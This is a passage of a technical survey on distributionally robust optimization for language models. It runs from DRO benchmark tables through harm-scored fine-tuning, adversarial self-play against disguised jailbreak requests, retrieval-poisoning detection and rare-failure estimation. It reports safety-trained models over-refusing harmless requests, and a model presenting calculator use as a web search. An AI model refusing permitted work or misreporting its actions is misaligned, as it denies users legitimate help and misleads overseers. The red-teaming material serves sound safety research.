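| Topic groups | 5.2% | 95.0% | 16.5% | 80.5% |
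| Chi-squared | 4.7% | 95.1% | 15.7% | 81.6% |
| CVaR | 24.4% | 89.0% | 11.2% | 69.2% |
| KL | 28.1% | 92.5% | 17.5% | 81.2% |
| P-DRO | 35.0% | 84.2% | 30.3% | 79.9% |
| RP-DRO | 50.7% | 86.6% | 53.5% | 76.6% |
| Group DRO, true groups | 67.7% | 77.9% | 55.2% | 72.4% |

On the tweets, RP-DRO came within two points of a method that used group labels, and its average accuracy was higher. None of the sets whose weights depend only on the loss improved on ERM, and CVaR did worse than ERM on both measures. On the reviews, RP-DRO was again the best of the methods without group labels, but it was 17 points behind Group DRO. The gap was wider still on photographs of faces, where RP-DRO reached 55.8%, compared with 43.3% for the KL set and 89.2% for Group DRO.

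Topic groups did worse than ERM on the tweets. The standard deviations are 5.5 and 7.0 points, so the difference may be due to chance, but the topics clearly did not help. A topic contains tweets of every label, and its vocabulary need not follow dialect, so the adversary could not increase the weight on one of the 16 groups alone. The same obstacle arises in BiasedSST. Michel and colleagues kept common words such as "so", which most topic models drop, so that the topics might reflect the added phrase. But a topic of reviews that begin with "so ," would still be about 95% negative, and putting more weight on it would reinforce the shortcut.

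The rule for choosing which version of a model to keep explains part of the differences. When Michel and colleagues used group labels on the validation data to choose the version, worst-group accuracy on FDCL18 was 34.1% for ERM, 43.1% for the KL set and 47.6% for P-DRO. P-DRO's lead over the KL set shrank from 12.7 points to 4.5, a gap within the variation between runs. On a smaller collection of 25,000 tweets, the lead was 15 points without group labels and 14 with them. RP-DRO was not part of this comparison.

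### Random labels

Michel and colleagues replaced a share of BiasedSST's training labels with random ones to test whether the learned adversary avoids wrong labels. BiasedSST has two possible labels, so a random one is right half the time, and replacing 10% makes about 5% wrong. The average accuracy of the KL, chi-squared and CVaR methods fell from about 85% to 65%, while RP-DRO's fell by about 5 points. When half of the labels were random, no method did better than guessing.

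A drop this large is plausible for the KL set. Its radius in this test was 1 nat, which lets the adversary place about 55% of the weight on 5% of the examples. If wrong labels get more than half of the weight, a classifier that cannot recognise them does best by giving both labels similar probabilities. Accuracy did fall quickly towards 50% in all four groups under these methods, while under RP-DRO it fell much more slowly in each group.

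The test used only one setting for each method, and a smaller radius would have reduced the damage to the KL set. The 15-point gap therefore shows that these settings differ in sensitivity to noise, but it may overstate the difference between well-tuned methods.

The weights themselves give more direct evidence. After one pass through the data without added noise, Michel and colleagues compared the 10% of validation reviews with the highest losses to the 10% that RP-DRO's adversary weighted most heavily. Positive reviews with "so ," made up 9% of the first set and 26% of the second. This group is only about 2.5% of the data, so it can fill at most about a quarter of either set. The adversary's set therefore contained nearly all of the group, while the high-loss set contained a little over a third. The other high-loss reviews were mostly hard cases, such as a review labeled "negative" that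 neutrally described an absurdist comedy.

### When a stronger adversary does worse

These results are surprising at first because RP-DRO's adversary is a sizeable model, with the same architecture as the classifier for the reviews. A network of that size, trained for long enough, should come close to the exponential weights and be similarly sensitive to noise. To find out why it doesn't, Michel and colleagues let the adversary take extra gradient steps between classifier updates. They used a linear classifier on artificial data with one common and one rare group, and compared a linear adversary with networks of two and four hidden units. Worst-group accuracy fell as the adversary took more steps, and it fell further with bigger adversaries.

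Extra steps bring the adversary closer to the worst distribution in the stated uncertainty set without changing the set itself. Part of the restriction in RP-DRO therefore comes from the optimiser, and a developer who describes the set only by the adversary's architecture and KL penalty leaves out the optimiser's effect on the result. The DRO bound is also weaker than it looks, because it holds for the maximum over the set, and an adversary that moves one step at a time may never reach that maximum.

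Michel and colleagues' training curves suggest that simultaneous updates help by keeping training stable, rather than by keeping the adversary away from noisy examples, the effect they had expected. With a linear classifier and a linear adversary, the problem is convex for the classifier and concave for the adversary, so any point where both gradients are zero is a solution. Simultaneous updates reached a solution, with equal accuracy on both groups, but training did not converge when the adversary took 100 steps per classifier update. Overfitting to noise is unlikely to explain that failure, because a linear adversary can hardly memorise individual wrong labels.

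The evidence on text is more limited but supports the same conclusion. Michel and colleagues replaced P-DRO's language model with a much weaker one, which had a perplexity of 227 on the reviews, compared with 50 for the original. Worst-group accuracy on BiasedSST was 43.7% with the weak adversary and 35.0% with the strong one, although results varied widely between runs.

*Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (2025) treats P-DRO, with suitable regularisation, as an example of a game that is convex–concave beneath its neural parametrisation. Such theory may show when training finds the game's solution. Given these experiments, a developer who got closer to that solution would still have to check that the classifier had improved.

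### Limiting the length of the description

*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* builds the restriction into the uncertainty set. It assumes that, for a given label, the groups that matter have short descriptions. Picking 20 unrelated comments out of 1,000 takes about 138 bits, because there are about $10^{41.5}$ ways to do it. Naming one word from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 16 bits. An adversary whose bit limit falls between the two can raise the weight of every comment containing a given word, but it cannot list the mislabelled comments one by one.

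Formally, the method starts from a prior $\pi$ over weight functions, chosen before seeing the data. The adversary may use an average of weight functions under any distribution $\nu$ with $\mathrm{KL}(\nu\|\pi)\le\gamma$. Let $\mathcal W(\gamma)$ be the resulting class of functions, with values between 0 and 1. The CVaR version of the problem is

$$\min_{\theta,\eta}\;\max_{w\in\mathcal W(\gamma)}\;\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb E_p\big[(\ell_\theta(x,y)-\eta)\,w(x,y)\big]+\eta.$$

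If $w$ could be any function, the adversary would set it to 1 wherever the loss exceeds $\eta$ and to 0 elsewhere, which gives ordinary CVaR. For a linear adversary and a suitable prior, the limit $\gamma$ becomes a limit on the size of the adversary's coefficients.

The theory gives two reasons to keep $\gamma$ small. The error in estimating the worst-case loss from $n$ examples is at most of the order

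$$\frac M\alpha\sqrt{\frac{\gamma+d\log n}{n}},$$

leaving out smaller terms, where $M$ is the largest possible loss and $d$ is the number of parameters in the classifier. For BERT, with about 110 million parameters and 269,000 training comments, $d$ is so large that the bound is empty whatever $\gamma$ is. The second result bounds how pessimistic the trained model can be, by a constant times $(M/\alpha)(1-n^{-\gamma})$. With 10,000 examples, the last factor is 0.60 at $\gamma=0.1$ and 0.9999 at $\gamma=1$, so only a very tight limit makes a difference. The theorems support a preference for simpler adversaries but do not help to choose one.

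In practice, the adversary takes the features in the classifier's last layer and the label as input. It is either a linear layer with a penalty on large coefficients or a small network with a limit on how much information its hidden layer can carry. The table gives worst-group accuracy for BERT on CivilComments, with standard errors between 0.5 and 0.9 points. The 72 groups are the usual 16 plus those formed from every pair of identities.

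| Method | 16 groups | 72 groups |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 57.2% | 52.8% |
| CVaR | 60.2% | 56.5% |
| Reweighting by label | 67.7% | 61.9% |
| Just Train Twice | 69.4% | 60.5% |
| Bitrate-constrained, linear | 68.9% | 62.5% |
| Bitrate-constrained, network | 68.7% | 62.9% |
| Group DRO | 70.0% | 63.0% |

The restriction closes most of the gap between CVaR and Group DRO. But reweighting by label alone, without an adversary, comes within about a point of the restricted adversary. Since the adversary's weights can depend on the label, its gain may have come mostly from giving toxic comments more weight.

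The image experiments provide better evidence that the stated limit matters. On photographs of birds and faces, the restricted adversary's top tenth contained a larger share of the minority groups than CVaR's. Loosening the limit reduced this share towards CVaR's. With random label noise in the same two datasets, worst-group accuracy held up better under the restriction than under CVaR or Just Train Twice. In an artificial example, an adversary that could use only a few features raised the weights of the minority points but not those of the mislabelled ones. There is no matching noise test on text.

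The best results also required some group labels. The network version reached 52.4% accuracy on the worst group of faces when its settings were tuned on average validation accuracy, and 80.9% when tuning used the group labels.

### Sets that leave the training texts

P-DRO and RP-DRO only reweight collected examples, so neither covers a paraphrase that is missing from the training data. Wen and Yang (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling*, criticise both methods for this and train the predictor on the adversary's own samples. Their method, GAS-DRO, uses a diffusion model, which generates data by gradually removing noise from a random starting point. The uncertainty set contains every setting $\psi$ of the diffusion model whose reconstruction loss on the real data stays below a budget:

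$$\{\,q_\psi:\;J(\psi,p)\le\varepsilon\,\}.$$

Up to terms that do not depend on $\psi$, the budget also bounds $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q_\psi)$. This is the reverse of the divergence in an ordinary KL ball, and it stays finite when $q_\psi$ produces examples that $p$ never would. In each round, the method adjusts the diffusion model to produce data on which the predictor does badly, with a penalty that grows whenever the diffusion model exceeds its budget. The predictor then trains on a fresh sample.

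The divergence alone would be a weak safeguard for text. A mixture of 90% real text and 10% anything else, even random strings, lies within $\log(1/0.9)\approx0.105$ nats of the real text. The worst case stays plausible because of the generator's limited ability to produce such strings and the way they affect its training loss.

Wen and Yang tested GAS-DRO on handwritten digits and on forecasts of electricity's carbon emissions, but not on text. For the forecasts, they trained on 438 sequences from California and tested on 14 sets from other years and regions. The mean squared error averaged 0.0163 for GAS-DRO, 0.0259 for P-DRO and 0.0450 for ordinary training. Ordinary training with extra data from a diffusion model reached 0.0271, so generated data without any adversary accounts for about three fifths of GAS-DRO's improvement over ordinary training.

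Labels would be a further difficulty with text. In a forecast, the correct answer is the next number in the generated sequence, but a generator of labelled comments would have to write each comment and also label it correctly. The adversary gains most where the label is wrong, as it was when a Wasserstein adversary inserted "not". Wen and Yang's analysis also uses a Wasserstein distance to measure how well the generator can match a test distribution, so applying it to text would again require a sensible distance between sentences.

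### One annotator's habit

The noise tests for RP-DRO and bitrate-constrained DRO used random errors, which are the easiest kind for a restricted adversary to ignore, but human annotators repeat their mistakes. Suppose the 20 mislabelled comments in the earlier example all contain the word "queer", and one annotator marked them as toxic because of it. "Contains this word and has the label toxic" is a short description, and an adversary that can express it will give these comments 40% of the weight and the rare group 60%, the same weights as unrestricted CVaR. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* warns that if the adversary can separate the mislabelled points, the classifier will presumably memorise them.

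Some habits are easy to find from the text alone. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019) studied datasets whose annotators write the examples themselves. A BERT model could identify which of the most productive annotators had written an example, with high confidence in a large fraction of cases. An adversary of similar size could therefore raise the weight of one annotator's examples, whether that annotator's labels were unusual or wrong.

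Habits are harder to detect when annotators label texts that other people wrote. In *You Are What You Annotate* (2023), a model given only the text often could not reproduce the labels of different annotators. Adding a learned vector for each annotator let the model adjust its predictions. An adversary without annotator information would miss a habit unrelated to the wording, but it could still find one that depends on a single word.

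Hiding the label from the adversary would prevent it from isolating the mislabelled comments. If 80 other comments with "queer" are labelled correctly, the 20 errors remain a fifth of the comments with that word, however much weight the word receives. But the same restriction would make BiasedSST unsolvable, because an adversary given only the text would upweight the positive reviews with "so ," together with the far more numerous negative reviews that contain the same phrase. To an adversary that does have the label, examples from a rare group that breaks a shortcut can look identical to examples mislabelled by an annotator who misread a word, since both form a simple pattern of text and label with a high loss.

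A developer can use records of who labelled what to tell the two apart. *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing* (2021) models the biases that annotators in the same demographic group share, and estimates these biases and the true labels while training the classifier. A simpler approach is to check whether most of the examples the adversary upweights come from one annotator, and to have other people relabel a sample of them.

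## Why high loss does not find dangerous inputs

Restricting the adversary can keep it from upweighting random errors, but it still gives more weight to examples with higher loss. DRO can therefore guard against dangerous failures only if the examples that lead to them have high loss, and often they don't.

A model's loss on a text, the accuracy of its answer and the harm the answer does are separate quantities. A fluent request for help with a fraud is easy to predict, so its log loss is low. A menu with half its characters garbled has a high log loss and harms nobody. Correct instructions for making a poison are dangerous because they are correct, whereas a chatbot's error about the year of a treaty rarely matters.

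Training on recorded answers does not remove the problem. Suppose the recorded answer to a dangerous request is a refusal, and the model refuses with probability 0.999. If we count only the choice between refusing and complying, the loss is $-\log 0.999\approx0.001$, too low for the adversary to give the example any weight. But the model would still comply with about 1,000 in a million such requests.

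### Log loss on harmful text

*An Empirical Study of Metrics to Measure Representational Harms* (2023) compared the log loss of older language models on harmful and benign statements. For BERT-base, the average was 2.30 on harmful statements and 2.08 on benign ones, with standard deviations of 1.42 and 1.48. If the losses in both sets were normally distributed, a random harmful statement would have a higher loss than a random benign one about 54% of the time, barely more often than the 50% expected by chance.

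Low loss can even be a sign that text is harmful. *Perplexed by Quality* (2022) trained a language model on harmful web pages, then flagged other pages as harmful when their perplexity under that model was low.

Some attacks do have high loss. Programs that search for an attack one symbol at a time often produce unreadable strings, and Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) note in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* that perplexity filters can defend against these. Readable attacks are harder to detect. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) describes a method for detecting documents that an attacker has planted for a chatbot to look up. Whole-document perplexity was ineffective, so the method compares the perplexity of the document's parts.

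No published study appears to have measured how much a current chatbot's highest-loss examples overlap with the inputs that make it do harm. The comparison of harmful and benign statements comes closest, but a harmful statement differs from a request that leads to a harmful answer.

### One request in a million

Even if every dangerous request had a high loss, most uncertainty sets would give them little weight because they are rare. CVaR at 5% ($\alpha=0.05$) multiplies an example's weight by at most 20, so requests that make up one in a million of the data get at most 1/50,000 of the total weight. Giving them a tenth of the weight would require a multiplier of 100,000, which means setting $\alpha=0.00001$.

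In a dataset of 100 million requests, the worst slice at that level contains 1,000 requests, and the whole dataset contains 100 dangerous ones. If 1% of the labels are wrong, the dataset also contains a million mislabelled requests. If the dangerous and mislabelled requests have the same distribution of losses, all higher than the rest, the slice would contain an average of about 0.1 dangerous requests.

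A KL ball needs a radius of only about 1.06 nats to include the distribution that gives the dangerous requests a tenth of the weight. But the adversary would not choose that distribution. Under its exponential weights, mislabelled examples with the same loss as the dangerous requests would together get 10,000 times as much weight.

These calculations assume that the data contain some dangerous requests. Reweighting cannot add texts that nobody collected, and the attacks a developer fears most may not exist yet.

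### A loss that scores harm

A developer can replace the log loss with a measure of harm. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) added CVaR to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model to give answers that a second model scores highly. Liu, Wu and colleagues build on this method in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026). They argue that limits on average harm let very safe answers offset harmful ones.

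The objective is

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb E_x\big[\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(G(x,Y)\big)\big],$$

where $Y$ is an answer that the model $\pi$ gives to prompt $x$, and $G$ is its score minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. CVaR here is the average over the lowest-scoring fraction $\alpha$ of answers. Earlier methods fix $\alpha$ during training, while Liu, Wu and colleagues train one model that takes $\alpha$ as an input, so that a user can choose the degree of caution later.

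The table gives results for Pythia-70M, a very small language model, on prompts that test for 19 kinds of harm. Higher scores mean less harm, and the standard deviations over five runs are about 0.2.

| Training | Average score, worst 20% of answers | Average score, worst 80% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2.83 | −2.38 |
| CVaR at 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| CVaR at 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| Adjustable $\alpha$ | 8.54 | 9.19 |

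Training on the worst tenth made the worst answers much better. It also did better on the broader measure, where training at 0.9 should have had the advantage, so part of the gap between the two may come from the optimisation rather than the objective.

The scores come from a learned model of harm, which a language model can exploit, and they don't measure whether the answers were useful. The smallest $\alpha$ in training was 0.1, ten thousand times the level in the rarity calculation. The objective applies CVaR only across answers to the same prompt and averages over prompts, so a rare dangerous prompt keeps its small weight.

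DRO over prompts becomes more promising once a developer has both a harm score and a sample of dangerous requests. Suppose the sample contains 10,000 requests, and the developer has estimated the probability of a harmful answer to each. CVaR at 5% then trains on the 500 requests with the highest estimated probabilities. In an average over the whole sample, the many easy refusals would obscure these requests. It no longer matters that such requests are rare in everyday use, because the developer collected them on purpose.

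Errors by the scoring model then replace wrong labels as the problem. If the model mistakenly gives 1% of the requests the highest harm score, those requests can receive a fifth of the weight. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) addresses such errors at deployment by calibrating machine ratings so that the CVaR of human harm scores stays below a chosen limit. Generating an acceptable answer took less computation when the machine ratings agreed more closely with the human ones.

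### A labelled group of dangerous requests

A model trained only to minimise a harm score can succeed by refusing everything, so developers also train on harmless requests and penalise refusals of those. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used 26,000 requests, half of them harmful, from WildJailbreak, a collection of harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them. If one in a million requests in everyday use is harmful, this mixture multiplies the weight of harmful requests by 500,000.

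The proportions were fixed, so this was not Group DRO, but it shows what training on labelled dangerous requests can achieve. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from 2024. "Disguised" requests hide their purpose, and the harmless requests in the last column were written to look like them. The last row is for a method that generates new attacks during training.

| Training | Harmful answers, plain requests | Harmful answers, disguised requests | Harmless requests answered |
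|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.6% | 74.2% | 99.2% |
| Fixed requests | 0.5% | 51.4% | 98.3% |
| Newly generated attacks | 0.5% | 27.2% | 95.5% |

Training on fixed requests nearly eliminated harmful answers to plain requests, but the model still gave harmful answers to half of the disguised ones. Both kinds of training also lowered the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general helpfulness, from 36.9% to 22.5% with fixed requests and 21.0% with new attacks. Adding ordinary fine-tuning examples raised the win rates to 35.5% and 38.1%, respectively, but with new attacks it also raised the rate of harmful answers to disguised requests from 27.2% to 37.2%.

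Some safety methods make models refuse far more harmless requests. Liu, Jiang and colleagues also tested LLM-LAT, an earlier method, on Llama-3.1-8B. It removed nearly all harmful answers, but the model went from answering 92.4% of the harmless requests in XSTest to answering 0.4%. These requests only sound dangerous, such as asking how to kill a Linux process.

A worst-case objective could also help here. Suppose Group DRO scores harmful requests by the rate of harmful answers and harmless requests by the rate of refusals. A model that refuses 99.6% of the harmless requests then has a worst-group loss of 0.996, even if it never gives a harmful answer.

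### Training on newly generated attacks

Adversarial training adds attacks that are missing from the data. In the method behind the last row of the table, one language model plays two parts. As attacker, it rewrites a request to make it more deceptive, and as defender, it answers the result. A separate classifier then scores the exchange. The attacker gains when the defender gives a harmful answer or refuses a harmless request:

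$$\min_A\;\max_D\;\mathbb E\big[r(a,d)\big].$$

The attacker's strategy $A$ produces the attack $a$, the defender's strategy $D$ produces the answer $d$, and $r$ is the defender's score. This setup resembles DRO with an uncertainty set that contains every distribution of requests the attacker can write.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues prove that, if a refusal always scores zero, every request gets a score of at least zero at a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy. They count such scores as safe. The defender can secure zero by refusing everything, so its equilibrium score is at least zero. If some request led to a negative score, the attacker would gain by switching to it, so the state would not be an equilibrium.

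The guarantee is only as reliable as the classifier, and training may never reach an equilibrium. The guarantee also does not ensure that the model is useful, since a model that refuses everything would satisfy it.

An attacker that trains against a fixed defender tends to reuse the same tactic. In the same experiments, such an attacker used a single tactic in 86.3% of its attacks. When both sides trained together, no tactic made up more than 30% of attacks.

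Paulus and colleagues use separate models for the attacker and the defender, and give the attacker a narrower goal. If the attacker won whenever the defender did badly, it could succeed by making the defender produce gibberish, much as a DRO adversary puts weight on garbled text. Their attacker therefore wins only if it gets a helpful answer to a harmful request or a refusal of a harmless one. Its rewrite of the request must also keep the original meaning.

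This training cut the rate of harmful answers to disguised requests from 69.6% to 8.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 58.6% to 6.4% for Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen's failure rate against three attack programs that adapt to the defended model fell from 45–62% to 7–25%.

Qwen's compliance with harmless requests designed to resemble attacks fell from 100% to 94.4%, while Llama's fell from 98.8% to 69.9%. Paulus and colleagues describe compliance as slightly decreased, which is fair for Qwen but understates Llama's drop. Because the requests resemble attacks, these figures overstate the effect on everyday use. On XSTest, Llama's compliance rose from 84.4% to 88.0%.

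Most of the safety gain did not require an attacker that kept improving. When the attacker learned only to produce rewrites in the right format, Qwen's rate of harmful answers was 16.6%, so 53 points of the 61-point reduction remained. Other choices mattered more. The rate was 30.8% when the judge scored answers one at a time instead of comparing two, and 49.5% when the latest versions of the models generated the training examples instead of versions averaged over past training steps.

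Generated attacks can still miss ordinary variations. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) observe that adversarially trained models remain vulnerable to simple changes of tense or language, and attribute this to poor coverage of the prompt distribution. Their method uses a diffusion language model to generate varied and likely prompts, then searches for small perturbations of these prompts that cause failures. They report substantially higher robustness than earlier methods.

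Training can also teach a model only how to begin an answer. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that a model that always starts with a refusal looks safe in ordinary tests, even if it cannot recover once it has started a harmful answer. Its method therefore trains the model to correct harmful openings that it generated under attack.

### Estimating rare failure rates

A test made up of attacks does not show how often a model will fail in everyday use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, estimate that rate from about 1.3 million real ChatGPT conversations. They keep the beginning of each conversation, let an unreleased model write the next answer, and count instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

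In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.5. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting how often it would use a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the actual rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments.

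OpenAI says the method cannot be expected to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million conversations.

Importance sampling can estimate smaller probabilities for a given request. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, change a model's internal activations to create an unsafe version $q$ of the original model $p$. They sample answers $y$ to a request $x$ from the unsafe version and correct for the difference:

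$$\Pr_p(\text{harm}\mid x)=\mathbb E_{y\sim q(\cdot|x)}\left[\frac{p(y|x)}{q(y|x)}\,h(y)\right],$$

where $h(y)$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. This is the same likelihood-ratio identity that DRO uses for reweighting. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely to give a certain harmful answer, that answer counts for a thousandth.

With 500 samples, the method can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. Such small probabilities matter when people can repeat a request many times. In a test of 313 harmful requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them with one attempt per request, and at least one harmful answer to 74.0% with 10,000 attempts per request.

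When Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase the requests, without trying to make them more effective, the probability of harm often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request, it rose from about one in eight million to 28%. A low estimate for one wording is therefore weak evidence that the probability is low for another. The method also requires access to the model's weights and a judge that recognises harm.

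*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the model's answers. It breaks a rare event into a series of less rare steps. If a tenth of prompts pass the first of five severity thresholds, and a tenth of those that pass each threshold also pass the next, the probability of passing all five is $0.1^5$, or one in 100,000. At each step, the method generates new prompts near those that passed. The tests covered overlong and repetitive answers, not harmful ones, and used artificial prompts, so the probabilities do not apply to everyday use.

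Developers can also extrapolate from smaller tests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each test request produces a given harmful output. Let $Q(n)$ be the threshold that this probability exceeds for one request in $n$. They find that $-\log Q(n)$ falls roughly as a power of $n$. For example, if $Q$ is one in a million at $n=100$ and one in 10,000 at $n=1{,}000$, then $-\log Q$ falls by a third with each tenfold increase in $n$, so $Q$ would be about 1.7% at $n=100{,}000$.

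When 900 requests were used to predict the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. The forecasts assume that later requests come from the same distribution as the test requests, and they were not tested on a different distribution. The assumption would fail if attackers adapted to the model or users found new purposes for it.

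## Sets for preference data and reinforcement learning prompts

After a language model learns to predict text, developers train it further to give good answers. This stage, called post-training, uses two main kinds of data. Each example in preference data contains a prompt, two answers and a record of which answer a person preferred or a reward model scored higher. Reinforcement learning data contain prompts, sometimes with reference answers. The model writes its own answers during training, and a reward model or an automatic checker scores them. A mathematics checker, for instance, compares the final number with the reference answer.

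A developer who wants to use DRO here must first decide whether the adversary may reweight prompts, answers, or passages within answers, because each choice gives a different uncertainty set. Suppose a model makes four attempts at a word problem about the cost of yogurt. Three are right, and the fourth correctly finds that the buyer needs 15 packs but doesn't multiply by the price. An adversary that reweights prompts must give all four attempts the same weight. One that reweights answers can put more weight on the fourth attempt, and one that reweights passages can put more weight on just the last step of that attempt.

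| Unit | What the adversary can make more common | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded preference | Reversed preferences | Prompts and answers |
| Preference pair | Pairs on which the model disagrees with the record | The content of each pair |
| Prompt | Prompts that the model answers badly | The answers to each prompt |
| Group | A topic, a kind of user or a level of difficulty | The mix within each group |
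| Passage | Passages that scored worse than expected | The wording of the answers |

An uncertainty set can reweight a different unit from the one its designers intended. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) aims to protect against new mixtures of prompts, but its method for preference data puts a total variation ball around the distribution of whole examples. If two pairs share a prompt, the adversary can still give more weight to the one whose recorded preference differs from the model's. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* argues for making the recorded preference the unit. More data reduces uncertainty about prompts and answers, but it does little to reduce uncertainty about human preferences, which are inherently noisy.

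### A ball around preference pairs

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. For a prompt $x$ with preferred answer $y^+$ and rejected answer $y^-$, it computes the margin

$$m_\theta=\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+|x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-|x)}\right],$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model and $\beta$ sets the scale. The loss is $\log(1+e^{-m_\theta})$, as in Chu and colleagues' method.

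Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, put a ball around the distribution $\hat p$ of training pairs and minimise the worst case:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{D(q,\hat p)\le\rho}\;\mathbb E_q\big[\log(1+e^{-m_\theta})\big].$$

For the KL ball, Xu and colleagues use the standard exponential weights, proportional to $\exp(\ell_i/\tau)$, and choose the temperature $\tau$ directly instead of the radius.

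In a Wasserstein ball, moving a pair could on paper mean changing the prompt, either answer or the recorded preference. In practice, Xu and colleagues use the gradient penalty that approximates a type-2 ball, with the gradient taken with respect to the example $z$:

$$\frac1n\sum_i\ell_\theta(z_i)+\rho\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_i\|\nabla_z\ell_\theta(z_i)\|^2}.$$

Text is discrete, so such a gradient must be taken with respect to a continuous substitute, such as an embedding. The approximation also assumes that the radius shrinks to zero as the dataset grows, but a change in users' tastes does not shrink with more data.

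*TPO* explicitly lets the adversary shift only the prompt's embedding, and puts an infinite penalty on changing either answer. Besides the usual penalty on distance, it limits how far each embedding can move, which rules out very large changes to a few prompts.

*TPO* treats recorded preferences separately, and for these the worst case has a simple form. Reversing a preference changes the loss from $\log(1+e^{-m})$ to $\log(1+e^{m})$, an increase of exactly $m$. If the adversary may reverse a preference with probability up to $\rho$, it will do so only when $m$ is positive, and the worst-case loss is

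$$\log(1+e^{-m})+\rho\max(m,0).$$

For $\rho$ below one half, this is smallest at $m=\log\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$. At $\rho=0.05$ the best margin is 2.9, which corresponds to 95% confidence in the recorded preference. Ordinary DPO would keep increasing the margin.

### Simulated changes of preference

*Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that preferences in use can differ from those in training because annotators differ, the sample was selective or tastes drift. Xu and colleagues simulated such a change with GPT-2. The training preferences came from a reward that put 10% of its weight on anger and 90% on fear, and the evaluation rewards put progressively more on anger. DPO did best near the training mixture and got worse as the weight on anger grew, while both robust versions stayed stable. In a second test, they trained a 1-billion-parameter LLaMA model on pairs of qualities,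 such as truthfulness and complexity. Both robust versions beat DPO on all five evaluation measures, three of which were not used in training.

They also report large gains on general benchmarks, although it is less clear what distribution shift these benchmarks represent. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, LLaMA-3.2-3B scored 55% with DPO, 62% with the Wasserstein version and 74% with the KL version. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, the KL version raised the IFEval score from 62% to 75%, but the score on MuSR, a reasoning test, fell from 44% to 36%. The DPO baseline was probably weak, because in *TPO*'s experiments the same 8-billion-parameter model scored 75.4% on IFEval after ordinary DPO, and at best 79.6% with *TPO*. The training data and settings differed, but the gap between the two DPO baselines is about as large as the KL version's gain, which makes that gain hard to interpret.

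*TPO* offers a more direct test because it simulates three shifts separately. The group shift changes the proportions of six clusters of examples, the prompt shift replaces words with synonyms, and the preference shift changes the mixture of two reward functions. The table shows the worst-group accuracy of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, in predicting which answer gets the higher reward.

| Training | Group shift | Prompt shift | Preference shift | All three |
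|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 76.2% | 77.0% | 78.2% | 76.4% |
| Wasserstein ball over pairs | 78.9% | 82.2% | 81.5% | 78.8% |
| Group set only | 76.8% | 78.3% | 79.2% | 76.1% |
| Prompt set only | 80.4% | 81.1% | 83.0% | 79.7% |
| Preference set only | 78.0% | 79.8% | 80.0% | 76.1% |
| All three sets | 81.7% | 82.6% | 82.3% | 79.9% |

Moving prompt embeddings helped more than the group set in the first column and more than the preference set in the third, so containing the right shift does not explain which set helped most. Under the group shift, moving embeddings added 4.3 points, compared with 0.6 for the group set. Perturbing embeddings probably acts as a general regulariser, as it did for ordinary test accuracy in the earlier *FreeLB* experiments. The benefit also depends on the model. With LLaMA-3.2-1B, the Wasserstein ball over pairs lowered worst-group accuracy relative to DPO by 1.4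 to 2.6 points under every shift except the change of wording.

### Groups of annotators and users

*TPO* forms its clusters by applying K-means, an algorithm that groups nearby points, to embeddings of prompts and answers. This requires no labels, but the clusters depend on what an example is about, not on who judged it. If a group of annotators is spread evenly over the clusters, no mixture of the clusters can increase that group's weight.

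Xu and colleagues describe two earlier methods for groups of people. Ramesh and colleagues (2024) start from known groups, compute a DPO loss on each group's preference data, and train on the worst-case weighting of those losses. Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) infer the groups with an algorithm that alternates between assigning data to subpopulations and fitting a reward function to each. They then train for the subpopulation with the lowest reward.

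If two groups prefer opposite answers to the same prompt, then even with perfect labels the worst-case loss is smallest at $m=0$, where the model has no preference, as with the flipped labels earlier. A group set is more useful when one group's preferences are rare in the data but don't directly conflict with the other group's.

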